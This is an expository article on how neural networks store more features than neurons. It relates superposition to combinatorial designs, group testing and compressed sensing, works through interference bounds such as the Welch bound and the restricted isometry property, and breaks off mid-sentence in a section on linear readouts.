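# Combinatorial Designs, Group Testing and Compressed Sensing as Models of How Neural Networks Code Features

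## Features, neurons and codes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number in a layer is the activation of one neuron. A neuron typically takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Nobody assigns meanings to the neurons, so interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, have to work out what the activations represent.

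Neural networks would be easy to interpret if each neuron stood for one property, such as the color red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in vision models seem to do this. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties, and in large language models neurons that respond to only one property seem to be rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested on small networks the explanation that a layer can represent more properties than it has neurons if the activation patterns for those properties overlap. Under this explanation, the overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties are present in any one input.

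Mathematicians had already studied how to spread many items over few shared carriers, using combinatorial designs for farm trials, group testing for blood tests and compressed sensing for medical scans. These theories predict how much the items must interfere with one another, and they describe what a good arrangement looks like and how to read it.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". This definition leaves open which properties count. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but that would admit "cat plus car" alongside "cat" and "car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that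 a network learns before people do. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. The mathematics requires only a list of features with values, but the definition matters more in tests on real models, because the number of features depends on it.

Let F be the number of features, N the number of neurons in a layer, and $f = (f_1, \ldots, f_F)$ the feature values on one input. The features are sparse if only a small number k of these values differ from zero. The standard model of the layer's activations is

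$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \cdots + f_F w_F .$$

The matrix W has N rows and F columns. Column $w_i$, the direction of feature i, lists how much the feature adds to each neuron. "Mentions a dog" may be a complicated function of the text, but once the feature is present it adds a fixed pattern to h, scaled by its value. Part of the evidence for this linear picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A practical argument for it is that a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum, so it can pick up a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

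The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with $w_i$. If every direction has length one, the result is

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle .$$

The first term is the desired value. The sum is interference, the false signal that other active features add. It is zero when the directions are mutually orthogonal, but an N-dimensional space can contain at most N such directions.

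### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

It is tempting to treat polysemantic neurons as proof of crowding. A layer with two features and two neurons shows why they are not. Suppose first that each feature has its own neuron, so that h = (f₁, f₂). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to $w_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_2 = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations become

$$h = \left(\frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

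Feature 1 alone, at value 1, gives activations of about (0.71, 0.71), and feature 2 alone gives (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so each looks polysemantic when examined alone. But there are as many dimensions as features, and the two feature directions are still orthogonal. The features therefore do not interfere, and the inner product of h with $w_1$ returns f₁ exactly.

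For this reason Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions instead of neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps that of another feature in the set and a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A decoder here is a rule that turns activations back into feature values. Elhage and colleagues require only that there be more features than dimensions, which forces some overlap.

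Two neurons can represent three features using directions 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has an inner product of −½. If one feature is active at value 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which recovers the feature values exactly. If all three features are active at the same strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when no features are active, so no decoder can distinguish those two inputs.

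Whether the neuron axes matter depends on the layer. They matter in a layer with a ReLU, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If a ReLU is applied to the rotated two-feature code above, feature 2 alone gives (0, 0.71) instead of (−0.71, 0.71). Both readouts are then ½, so the ReLU has introduced interference. Training can reduce this interference by aligning features with neurons, but alignment is only a tendency, and polysemantic neurons can arise even in layers with more than enough neurons for every feature. Word embeddings have no step that acts on each neuron separately, and neither does a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. In these cases, N is just the number of dimensions.

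### Three older problems

Combinatorial design theory is the oldest of the three traditions. *Probabilistic Existence of Large Sets of Designs* (2017) traces it to Leonhard Euler, who asked in 1782 whether 36 officers, from six regiments and six ranks, could be arranged in a six-by-six square with no regiment or rank repeated in any row or column. In 1847 Thomas Kirkman studied families of three-element sets in which every pair of elements occurs together exactly once. For seven elements, such a family has seven sets. These ideas found a practical use in agricultural research, where crop varieties were compared on blocks of land that were often too small to hold every variety. The comparison is fair if every pair of varieties appears together in the same number of blocks. *Permutation groups, partition lattices and block structures* (2024) reports that Ronald Fisher became the first statistician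 at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England in 1919, and that Frank Yates joined in 1931. *R.A.Fisher, design theory, and the Indian connection* (2009) credits Yates with introducing such balanced designs into statistics in 1936.

Group testing began as a way to screen American conscripts for syphilis during the Second World War. The disease was rare, so nearly every blood test came back negative and gave little information. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing samples from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole pool, and a positive one means that at least one man is infected. In *Group Testing*, Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026) state the general problem as finding k defective items among many with as few tests as possible. In the nonadaptive version, the tester chooses all the pools in advance, and a table of zeros and ones records which item goes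 into which test. A network layer is nonadaptive in this sense, because training has set its weights before the input arrives.

Compressed sensing replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a sum. In the late 1970s seismologists were already getting sharper pictures of underground rock than sampling theory seemed to allow, according to *Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count* (What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences). The general theory arrived in 2004. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, started from a puzzling result in medical imaging, their exact reconstruction of a standard test image from frequency samples along just 22 lines. They proved that, with high probability, a signal with few nonzero entries has the smallest sum of absolute values among all signals that fit a modest number of random frequency samples. David Donoho announced similar results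 the same year. In *Compressed Sensing* (2006), he asked why anyone should collect all the data when compression will throw most of it away. If k of F entries are nonzero, roughly k log(F/k) measurements are enough.

Elhage and colleagues have already pointed out that superposition in neural networks is close to compressed sensing. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses the guarantees of compressed sensing as one step in a method for extracting features. Aldridge and colleagues call group testing a "Boolean counterpart" of compressed sensing. The terms correspond as follows.

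| Neural network | Compressed sensing | Group testing | Combinatorial design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature (F in all) | Entry of the signal | Item | Set |
| Active feature (k per input) | Nonzero entry | Defective item | (none) |
| Neuron (N in all) | Measurement | Test | Element |
| Column of W | Column of the measurement matrix | Tests that include the item | Members of the set |
| Activations h | Measured sums | Positive and negative outcomes | (none) |
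| Later layer | Reconstruction algorithm | Decoding algorithm | (none) |

Each column of W is the codeword for one feature. When most of its entries are zero, the codeword amounts to the set of neurons that the feature switches on, and w is the size of that set. The table has gaps for design theory because it describes only the code and has no signal or decoder.

### Where the correspondence may fail

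In the older fields a person chooses the code, usually to make a proof work, whereas in a network training determines the code solely by reducing the loss, a measure of error. Before applying a theorem about random matrices to a trained network, someone therefore has to check that the learned W has the property the proof needs. The decoders also differ. An engineer can run a long optimization on the measurements, but each neuron in a network's next layer computes only one weighted sum and one nonlinear step. That layer may also use a feature in further computation without accurately recovering its value.

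Features are also less interchangeable than soldiers in a blood test, so a good code may treat them unequally. Aldridge and colleagues mostly assume that every set of k defective items is equally likely, whereas "is written in French" and "mentions Paris" will often occur together. Two features that almost never occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference. Features that often occur together may need directions that overlap less, or the overlap may even help the decoder. Where errors on some features matter more than errors on others, training may give the most important features a dimension each and drop the least important altogether.

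Group testing treats each item as either present or absent, and some work on networks simplifies features in the same way. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), for instance, defines superposition for features that are either on or off. Real features can vary in strength, which compressed sensing can represent but the OR of group testing cannot. Some features may not fit the equation h = Wf, since Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models of quantities that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions.

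### What the older theories predict

Despite these differences, the correspondence yields predictions that one can check against weights and activations.

1. Interference has a floor. Once F exceeds N some overlap is unavoidable, and a theorem, the Welch bound, fixes how small the largest overlap can be. No network can do better, so the open question is how close training comes.
2. The number of neurons needed depends on the decoder. If one fixed linear map has to read every combination of k active features, N must grow nearly as fast as k². With the optimization used in compressed sensing, k log(F/k) is enough, up to a constant. Doubling k thus nearly quadruples the width in one case and less than doubles it in the other.
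3. Good codewords are sparse and regular. Every feature uses the same small number w of neurons, and every neuron serves the same number of features, which must then be Fw/N. With 1,000 features, 100 neurons and w = 5, that makes 50 features per neuron. Combinatorial designs add that every pair of neurons should occur together equally often.
4. Errors are rare but complete. In group testing a single negative test clears an item, so a healthy item looks defective only if the defective ones turn all of its tests positive. A network that works this way would read most inputs perfectly and occasionally report a feature that is not there. A purely linear readout would instead add a little error to almost everything.

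The floor and the limits on width hold for any network that meets their assumptions. A good designer might aim for regular codewords and all-or-nothing errors, but training could well produce something else.

### Kinds of evidence

A theorem covers every code that satisfies its conditions, including codes nobody has trained, but it cannot show that a given network satisfies them. A researcher can prove that a layer of a certain size can do a certain job by writing down its weights directly, but this hand-built network doesn't show whether training would find those weights.

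Researchers can study that question in small trained networks, one setting at a time. They invent the features, so they know F, k and what each feature means, and can compare the learned code with the predicted one entry by entry. But the outcome can change with the loss, the data or the activation function. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their results would carry over to real networks.

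Real models with publicly released weights don't come with a list of their features. Researchers have to choose a stand-in, such as treating each word fragment in the vocabulary as one feature, or estimate the feature directions from activations. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder finds information about the feature in h. At higher levels, a method recovers the feature's direction, or an intervention on the feature changes the model's behavior in the expected way. At the highest level, the account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Patterns in the inputs that most activate a neuron are weaker evidence than they seem, because in work by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the survey cites, random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as trained neurons did.

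## Lower bounds on interference between features

Taking the inner product of the activations h with $w_i$ is only one way to read feature i. A later layer can use any direction $v_i$, and a linear readout then gives

$$\langle v_i, h\rangle = \langle v_i, w_i\rangle f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle v_i, w_j\rangle .$$

The factor $\langle v_i, w_i\rangle$ is the gain, or how strongly the feature's own signal comes through. The factors $\langle v_i, w_j\rangle$ for $j \neq i$ are the cross-talk, or how strongly each other feature affects the reading. The F-by-F matrix $M = V^\top W$ has the gains on its diagonal and the cross-talk everywhere else. A perfect readout would make M the identity matrix.

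Overlap between two feature directions doesn't by itself cause cross-talk. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Reading "cat" along (1, −0.75) and "happy" along (0, 1.25) gives gains of exactly 1 and no cross-talk, because each readout direction is perpendicular to the other feature. Garg and colleagues also construct codes with more features than neurons in which a linear readout works even though the feature directions are highly correlated. A general lower bound on interference therefore has to apply to M, not just to the overlaps among the columns of W.

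### The rank-trace bound

Any such bound must also fix the gains, because multiplying every $v_i$ by a small number shrinks the cross-talk without making the features easier to tell apart. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives an example with three directions 120 degrees apart. Readouts with gains of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 have cross-talk of at most 1/20, but rescaling the gains to 1 raises it to 1/2.

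If every gain is 1, the total squared cross-talk satisfies

$$\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}^2 \;\geq\; \frac{F(F-N)}{N}.$$

The proof compares the rank of M with its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is F. The rank is at most N, because all the information passes through N neurons. Let P be the matrix that projects orthogonally onto the column space of M, so that PM = M. The squared entries of P add up to its rank, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

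$$F^2 = (\operatorname{tr} PM)^2 \;\leq\; \Big(\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2\Big) \;\leq\; N \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2 .$$

The diagonal contributes F to the last sum, and subtracting it leaves the bound.

Dividing by F shows that the total squared cross-talk into one readout averages at least F/N − 1. For 100 features on 50 neurons this bound is 1, equal to the squared gain, but the total is summed over 99 other features, and only the active ones interfere. If four others are active, chosen at random and with random values of 1 or −1, the typical interference when the bound is met is $\sqrt{4/99}$, or about 0.2.

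### The Welch bound

The matrix M has F(F − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest square among them is at least as large as the average square. Hence

$$\max_{i \neq j} |M_{ij}| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{F-N}{N(F-1)}} .$$

When all directions have length one and each feature is read along its own direction, the left side of the inequality is the coherence of the code, which is the largest overlap between two feature directions. In this form the inequality is the Welch bound. L. R. Welch published it in 1974 for designing signals in multichannel communications, according to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Welch–Rankin bound, after an earlier paper by R. A. Rankin on packing caps on a sphere.

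For three directions in a plane the bound is 1/2, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. With 50 neurons, the bound is 0.02 for 51 features, $1/\sqrt{99}$ (about 0.10) for 100, and 0.14 for 1,000. It hardly increases after that, because its limit for large F is $1/\sqrt{N}$.

That flattening is partly a weakness of the bound. Welch's full result is a family of inequalities, one for each whole number p:

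$$\mu^{2p} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{F-1}\left[\frac{F}{\binom{N+p-1}{p}} - 1\right],$$

where μ is the coherence. Datta and colleagues derive the whole family from the same argument about rank and trace, applied to the matrix whose entries are the p-th powers of the overlaps. Its diagonal entries are still 1, but its rank can be as high as the binomial coefficient. The case p = 1 is the ordinary bound. Higher cases become useful only when F is much larger than N. For a million directions in 50 dimensions, p = 1 gives 0.14 and p = 4 gives 0.20.

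### Codes that reach the bounds

The derivation of the Welch bound used two inequalities, and each has its own condition for equality. Take unit-length directions, each read along itself. The matrix $W^\top W$ then has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to F, and the total squared overlap is smallest when they are all equal. This happens exactly when

$$WW^\top = \frac{F}{N} I .$$

A code with this property is a unit-norm tight frame. It covers all N dimensions evenly, meaning that the squared inner products of any vector x with the F directions sum to F/N times the squared length of x. Unit-norm tight frames minimize total squared cross-talk. They also reach the Welch bound only if the largest overlap equals the average one, so every pair must overlap by the same amount, ignoring sign. Codes that meet both conditions are called equiangular tight frames.

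Five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon minimize the total squared overlap but don't reach the Welch bound on the largest overlap. Shi and colleagues use this code as an example of a tight frame, with a total squared overlap of exactly 7.5, the minimum for F = 5 and N = 2. Neighboring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by 0.81 in absolute value, while the Welch bound is 0.61. No five directions in a plane can reach that bound, because the lines through at least two of them must lie within 36 degrees of each other, which forces an overlap of at least 0.81.

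Equiangular tight frames exist only for some sizes. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) collects the known constructions and impossibility results. A real frame of this kind can have at most N(N + 1)/2 directions. When F = 2N, it also requires N to be odd and 2N − 1 to be a sum of two squares, which rules out 100 directions in 50 dimensions. The bound of 0.10 for that case still holds, but no code attains it exactly. Real frames of 100 directions do exist in 55 dimensions, where every pair overlaps by 1/11, and in 45 dimensions, where every pair overlaps by 1/9. Either frame can be built from the other by completing its rows to a full orthogonal basis. Apart from trivial cases, the infinite families that the paper lists all come from combinatorial designs, including Steiner systems.

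The size of a trained code need not satisfy such number-theoretic conditions, so a trained code that narrowly misses the Welch bound may still be as good as any code of its size.

### Tied and untied readouts

A readout is tied if it uses the feature directions themselves, $v_i = w_i$, and untied if it can use other directions. Requiring a gain of 1 makes sense when a later layer needs each feature at its true strength, but a readout that only has to minimize average error can do better with a lower gain.

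Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are uncorrelated, have mean zero and share the same variance σ². Summed over all features, the error is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of M − I. With unit-length directions and a tied readout, it is at least $\sigma^2 F(F-N)/N$. With an untied readout and no condition on the gains, it is at least $\sigma^2(F-N)$, because M can match the identity in at most N of its F dimensions. A unit-norm tight frame reaches both bounds, and the first is F/N times the second.

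For 100 features on 50 neurons, the errors are 100σ² for the tied readout and 50σ² for the best untied one. By this measure the tied readout is no better than reporting zero for every feature, which would also give 100σ². At a unit-norm tight frame, the best untied readout is $v_i = (N/F)\,w_i$, which is the tied readout scaled by a constant factor, here one half. This scaling leaves the ratio of cross-talk to gain unchanged, so the error is smaller only because the estimates shrink toward zero, not because the features are better separated.

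By this measure, sparsity does not help a linear readout. Making the features rarer lowers the variance and the error in the same proportion, so the best linear readout still explains on average only a fraction N/F of the variance. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two on-off features share one dimension, one along +1 and the other along −1. The best linear readout, with a constant added, explains half of each feature's variance however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains nearly all of the variance when the features are rare enough, because it fails only when both are active. The rank-trace bound therefore limits the accuracy of linear readouts but not of nonlinear decoders.

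### Many nearly orthogonal directions

A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, a fact people often cite in favor of superposition. The Welch bound is compatible with this because it falls toward zero as the dimension N grows.

A random construction shows where the exponential comes from. Build each direction from N entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{N}$, choosing the signs by coin flips. The inner product of two such directions is then an average of N random signs, and the probability that its size exceeds a tolerance δ is at most $2e^{-\delta^2 N/2}$. There are fewer than F²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs keeps every overlap within δ as long as

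$$F \leq e^{\delta^2 N/4} .$$

With δ = 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the guaranteed number of directions, so 2,000 dimensions allow at least about 485 million.

But h is a sum of several directions, and a small overlap between each pair limits only the interference from each active feature. If k other features are active at values up to 1, their total interference can reach kδ. For example, if δ = 0.2, five other features with value 1 and an overlap of 0.2 with $v_i$ make feature i appear fully present when it is absent.

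The terms usually have mixed signs and partly cancel. The AI Alignment Forum post *some costs of superposition* treats them as steps of a random walk, so the noise grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of k. The post took $\sqrt{8 \ln F / N}$ as the typical step size, but a commenter objected that two random directions typically overlap by much less. Their root-mean-square overlap is $1/\sqrt{N}$. With that correction, 20 active features in 2,000 dimensions produce typical noise of about 0.1, whereas the worst case allowed by δ = 0.2 is 4. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a similar gap between typical and worst cases for on-off features and a ReLU readout. In tight frames with low coherence, the readout identifies up to order N/log F active features with high probability, but in the equiangular tight frames they study, a guarantee for every possible set of active features holds only up to order $\sqrt{N}$.

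Sums can also collide, so that two different inputs produce the same activations. In the 120-degree code, three equally active features cancel out, which gives the same activations as no active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that no two inputs collide if features are nonnegative and at most two of the three are active at once.

In larger codes, very few active features can be enough for a collision, even if the pairwise overlaps are as small as possible. *Doubly transitive equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (2023) derives that any K directions are linearly independent if (K − 1)μ < 1, where μ is the coherence. For μ = 1/3, this covers any three directions. *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (2017) has an example with ten directions, some four of which are linearly dependent. At this coherence, the ten directions must span five dimensions.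 In a real frame of this size, four such directions add up to zero once some of their signs are flipped. Moving two of them to the other side of the equation gives two different pairs of features that produce identical activations at values of 1 or −1. No decoder can distinguish these inputs, although the code meets the Welch bound exactly.

### Leverage

The rank-trace bound depends only on F and N, and a particular code may be unable to reach it with any unit-gain readout. The smallest cross-talk that a given code allows depends on the leverage of each feature,

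$$\ell_i = w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} w_i ,$$

assuming that the directions span all N dimensions. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far a direction stands apart from the rest of the code. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all others has leverage 1. The leverages always add up to N, so the average is N/F.

The best linear readout $v$ for feature $i$ minimizes the total squared response $\sum_j \langle v, w_j\rangle^2 = v^\top WW^\top v$ while keeping the gain $\langle v, w_i\rangle$ at 1. The solution is $v = (WW^\top)^{-1}w_i/\ell_i$, which gives a total squared response of $1/\ell_i$. Subtracting 1 for the feature's own signal leaves squared cross-talk of $1/\ell_i - 1$. A feature with leverage $\ell_i = 1/2$ therefore has a total squared cross-talk of 1, even with its best linear readout.

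*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* adds this up over all features and compares it with the rank-trace floor. With c = N/F for the average leverage, the excess is

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{1}{\ell_i} - 1\right) - \frac{F(F-N)}{N} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{(\ell_i - c)^2}{c^2\,\ell_i} .$$

The right side is a weighted measure of how uneven the features' leverages are, and it is zero exactly when they are all equal. With the best linear readout, this unevenness is therefore the amount by which interference exceeds its lower bound, and features with very low leverage contribute most to it.

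*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small code that is convenient for testing the bound. The features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while those for heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Each feature in the triangle has leverage 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, so the total is 3, the number of dimensions. The best unit-gain readout has total squared cross-talk of 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1 = 3.5. This is 5 percent above the lower bound for five features in three dimensions, which is 10/3. The code would meet the bound exactly if all five features had leverage 3/5.

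### What closeness to the floor proves

Equal leverage does not make a code useful. Suppose 100 features share 50 neurons in pairs, with features 1 and 51 on neuron 1, features 2 and 52 on neuron 2, and so on. The code is two copies of the same basis, $W = [\,I \;\; I\,]$. Every leverage is $N/F = 1/2$, so the code is exactly at the rank-trace floor. But features 1 and 51 have the same direction, so no decoder can tell which of them is active. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* generalizes this example to any number of copies.

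The floor does not reveal this failure because it bounds only the total squared cross-talk. In the repeated basis, each feature receives cross-talk of 1 from its twin and none from the other 98. An ideal equiangular code, if one existed at this size, would spread the same total over 99 features, with cross-talk of about 0.10 from each. Coherence distinguishes the two codes, since it is 1 for the repeated basis. Squaring also removes the sign of the cross-talk. Changing the second copy to $-I$ turns a useless code into a good one for sparse features, because a ReLU readout can then recover nonnegative features exactly whenever no two from the same pair are active together. This change leaves every leverage the same, and both codes meet the floor exactly.

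Random codes also come close to the floor, because they too have nearly equal leverage, so closeness does not show that training found an efficient arrangement. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, seven random codes with the same shapes as released dictionaries had cross-talk between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor under their best linear readouts. Smaller random codes, with 100 features on 50 neurons, averaged about 1.02 times the floor. Evidence about training has to come from comparing a trained code with a random code of the same shape. All 40 released weight matrices in that study were farther from the floor than their random counterparts.

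The comparison also depends on the readout. With a tied readout, random unit directions have an average squared overlap of 1/N, nearly twice the floor when F = 2N. A measured ratio to the floor is therefore the product of two factors, one for how evenly the code spreads its leverage and one for how much worse the readout is than the best one for that code. Either factor could make a trained network's ratio high, but only the first can be calculated from W alone.

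## How many neurons each kind of decoder needs

The number of neurons a layer needs depends on the decoder and how often it may fail. A worst-case guarantee covers every set of k active features, while a typical-case guarantee covers most sets.

### Two features on one neuron

The difference between decoders appears even in the one-neuron code from Shi and colleagues, which stores two on-off features along +1 and −1, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p.

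A ReLU decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). It is right when neither feature is active and when exactly one is. When both are active they cancel, and the decoder reports neither. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), and the decoder therefore explains a share

$$1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

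of it. This is about 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01.

The best linear readout with a constant term explains a share of the feature's variance equal to the squared correlation between the feature and h. Both features contribute equally to the variance of h, so this share is one half for every p.

The ReLU decoder loses its advantage when p exceeds 1/3, because the features then occur together too often. Sharing the neuron also stops reducing the error at that point. If the neuron stored only feature 1 and the decoder guessed the average value for feature 2, the total squared error would be p(1 − p). With a shared neuron and a ReLU decoder, the error is 2p², which is smaller only when p is below 1/3.

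This code works very well in the typical case when features are rare. It has no worst-case guarantee for k = 2, and a better decoder would not help, because h is zero both when the two features are active and when neither is.

### Three directions in a plane

In the 120-degree code, raising all three features by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged, so three equally active features produce the same activations as none. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by assigning the three directions to red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) then produces the same activations as a salmon color (1, 2/3, 2/3).

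If the features are nonnegative and at most two are active, h determines all three values, but a single ReLU step does not recover them. When features 1 and 2 both have value 1, the inner products with the three directions are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU returns ½, ½ and 0, which shows the correct features as active but halves their values.

A decoder that searches for a solution can recover the values exactly. Any two candidates that fit h differ by the same amount in all three features. The decoder can therefore start from any candidate and shift all three values together until the smallest is zero. This gives the nonnegative candidate with the smallest sum, which is the true one whenever at least one feature is inactive.

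If features can take negative values, the code can handle only one active feature, because the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activations.

### Recovery by optimization

Compressed sensing extends this kind of search to large codes. Suppose two different inputs, each with at most k active features, produce the same activations. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and W maps it to zero. The code therefore gives every input with at most k active features its own activations exactly when every 2k of its directions are linearly independent, which requires at least 2k neurons. Random directions in 2k dimensions have this property.

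A decoder that tries every possible set of active features would take far too long, because for k = 20 and F = 100,000 there are about 4 × 10⁸¹ sets. Some sets of directions may also be so close to linearly dependent that a tiny disturbance of h changes the decoder's answer.

A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, deals with both problems. Kümmerle and Mixon (2026), in *Explicit restricted isometries with* $k=m^{2/3-o(1)}$, credit it to Candès and Tao. A code has the property of order k with constant δ if

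$$(1-\delta)\,\|f\|^2 \;\leq\; \|Wf\|^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\,\|f\|^2$$

for every f with at most k nonzero entries. In other words, W nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. The smallest such δ is written $\delta_k$. Applied to differences between inputs, a small $\delta_{2k}$ means that clearly different sparse inputs produce clearly different activations.

The standard decoder is basis pursuit. Among all vectors g with Wg = h, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum_i |g_i|$. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

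To see why it works, let f be the true input, S the set of its k active features, and e = g − f the error. Both f and g produce h, so We = 0. The sum of absolute values for g is no larger than for f, and the triangle inequality then gives

$$\sum_{i \notin S} |e_i| \;\leq\; \sum_{i \in S} |e_i| .$$

Any error is therefore concentrated on a few features. Now sort the entries of e outside S from largest to smallest and cut them into blocks of 2k. Let A contain S and the first block, 3k features in all. No entry in a later block exceeds the average size in the block before it. This implies that the lengths of the later blocks add up to at most $1/\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $e_A$, the part of the error on A. If W has the restricted isometry property of order 3k with constant δ, then

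$$0 = \|We\| \;\geq\; \left(\sqrt{1-\delta} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\delta}{2}}\right)\|e_A\| .$$

The factor in parentheses is positive when δ < 1/3, so the error must be zero on A. The first inequality then implies that the error is zero everywhere.

*Fourier Ratio and Restricted Isometry via Entropic Descent* (2026) gives a version of this theorem for δ < 1/4 that also allows imperfect data. Suppose the activations contain noise of length at most ν, and the absolute values of all but the k strongest features add up to σ. A version of basis pursuit that tolerates a mismatch of ν then has an error of length at most a constant times $\sigma/\sqrt{k} + \nu$. Allowing for weak features matters in neural networks, where many features may be faintly active at once. According to *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices* (2026), Cai and Zhang weakened the condition on W in 2014 by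 proving that $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt{2}$ is enough for exact recovery.

Random codes satisfy these conditions with N of order k log(F/k). For one fixed set of k directions, the probability that a random code distorts lengths too much falls exponentially with N. There are at most $(eF/k)^k$ such sets, so a random code probably works for all of them at once when N is a large enough multiple of the logarithm of that number, k log(eF/k). Basis pursuit therefore has a worst-case guarantee with N almost proportional to k.

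### The difficulty of checking a given code

A random code almost certainly has the restricted isometry property, but a researcher who takes W from a trained network has to check whether W has it. Checking every set of k directions takes too long when k is large, and there is probably no fast general method. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that a fast test for all matrices would also give a fast way to solve the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given total. That problem is NP-complete, so such a test exists only if P = NP.

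Relaxing the requirement does not make the restricted isometry property much easier to check. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves that deciding whether a matrix satisfies the property for some constant below 1 is coNP-complete. The proof relates this question to finding a small set of linearly dependent columns. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the hardness result to approximate certification, for every δ between 0 and 1.

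These theorems concern the hardest matrices, and the 2017 paper left open how hard the problem is for a typical random matrix. The property can also be easy to refute, since one small set of nearly dependent directions is enough. But failing to find such a set in a trained network does not prove that none exists.

### What coherence can certify

Coherence is easy to compute because it involves only pairs of directions. It also gives a bound on the restricted isometry constant. For any k unit-length directions, the k-by-k matrix of inner products has ones on its diagonal and entries of at most μ in size elsewhere. Gershgorin's circle theorem places every eigenvalue within (k − 1)μ of 1, and hence

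$$\delta_k \leq (k-1)\mu .$$

When F is much larger than N, the Welch bound keeps the coherence above about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the coherence-based bound on $\delta_k$ falls below 1 only for k up to about $\sqrt{N}$, or around 30 active features for 1,000 neurons. This limits what coherence can guarantee, but the code itself may support many more active features, and the k log(F/k) result shows that random codes do.

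Mathematicians have spent years trying to prove more than this for explicit codes, which a computer can generate without random choices. According to Kümmerle and Mixon, the best exponent of N rose from 1/2 to 1/2 plus about 5 × 10⁻²⁸, then in small steps to 1/2 plus about 8 × 10⁻⁸. They raised it to 2/3 in November 2026.

Their code deliberately has a higher coherence than the Welch bound requires. A few overlaps are of order $N^{-1/3}$, and the rest are only of order $N^{-2/3}$. They selected the directions so that any small group contains few of the large overlaps. The largest overlap is therefore a poor way to rank codes, as the dependent sets inside some equiangular tight frames already suggested. Kümmerle and Mixon also proved that no argument based only on the sizes of the overlaps can get past $N^{2/3}$ when F is much larger than N. A proof that goes further has to use cancellation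 between overlaps of different signs.

### One linear map for every input

A neuron in the next layer cannot run basis pursuit, because its weights do not depend on which features are active. Elhage and colleagues treat any feature stored along a direction as accessible to such a neuron. Garg and colleagues distinguish storing features from accessing them, and show that access requires a much wider layer than storage does.

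They look for the smallest N that allows a code W and readout directions $v_i$ with

$$|\langle v_i, Wf\rangle - f_i| < \varepsilon$$

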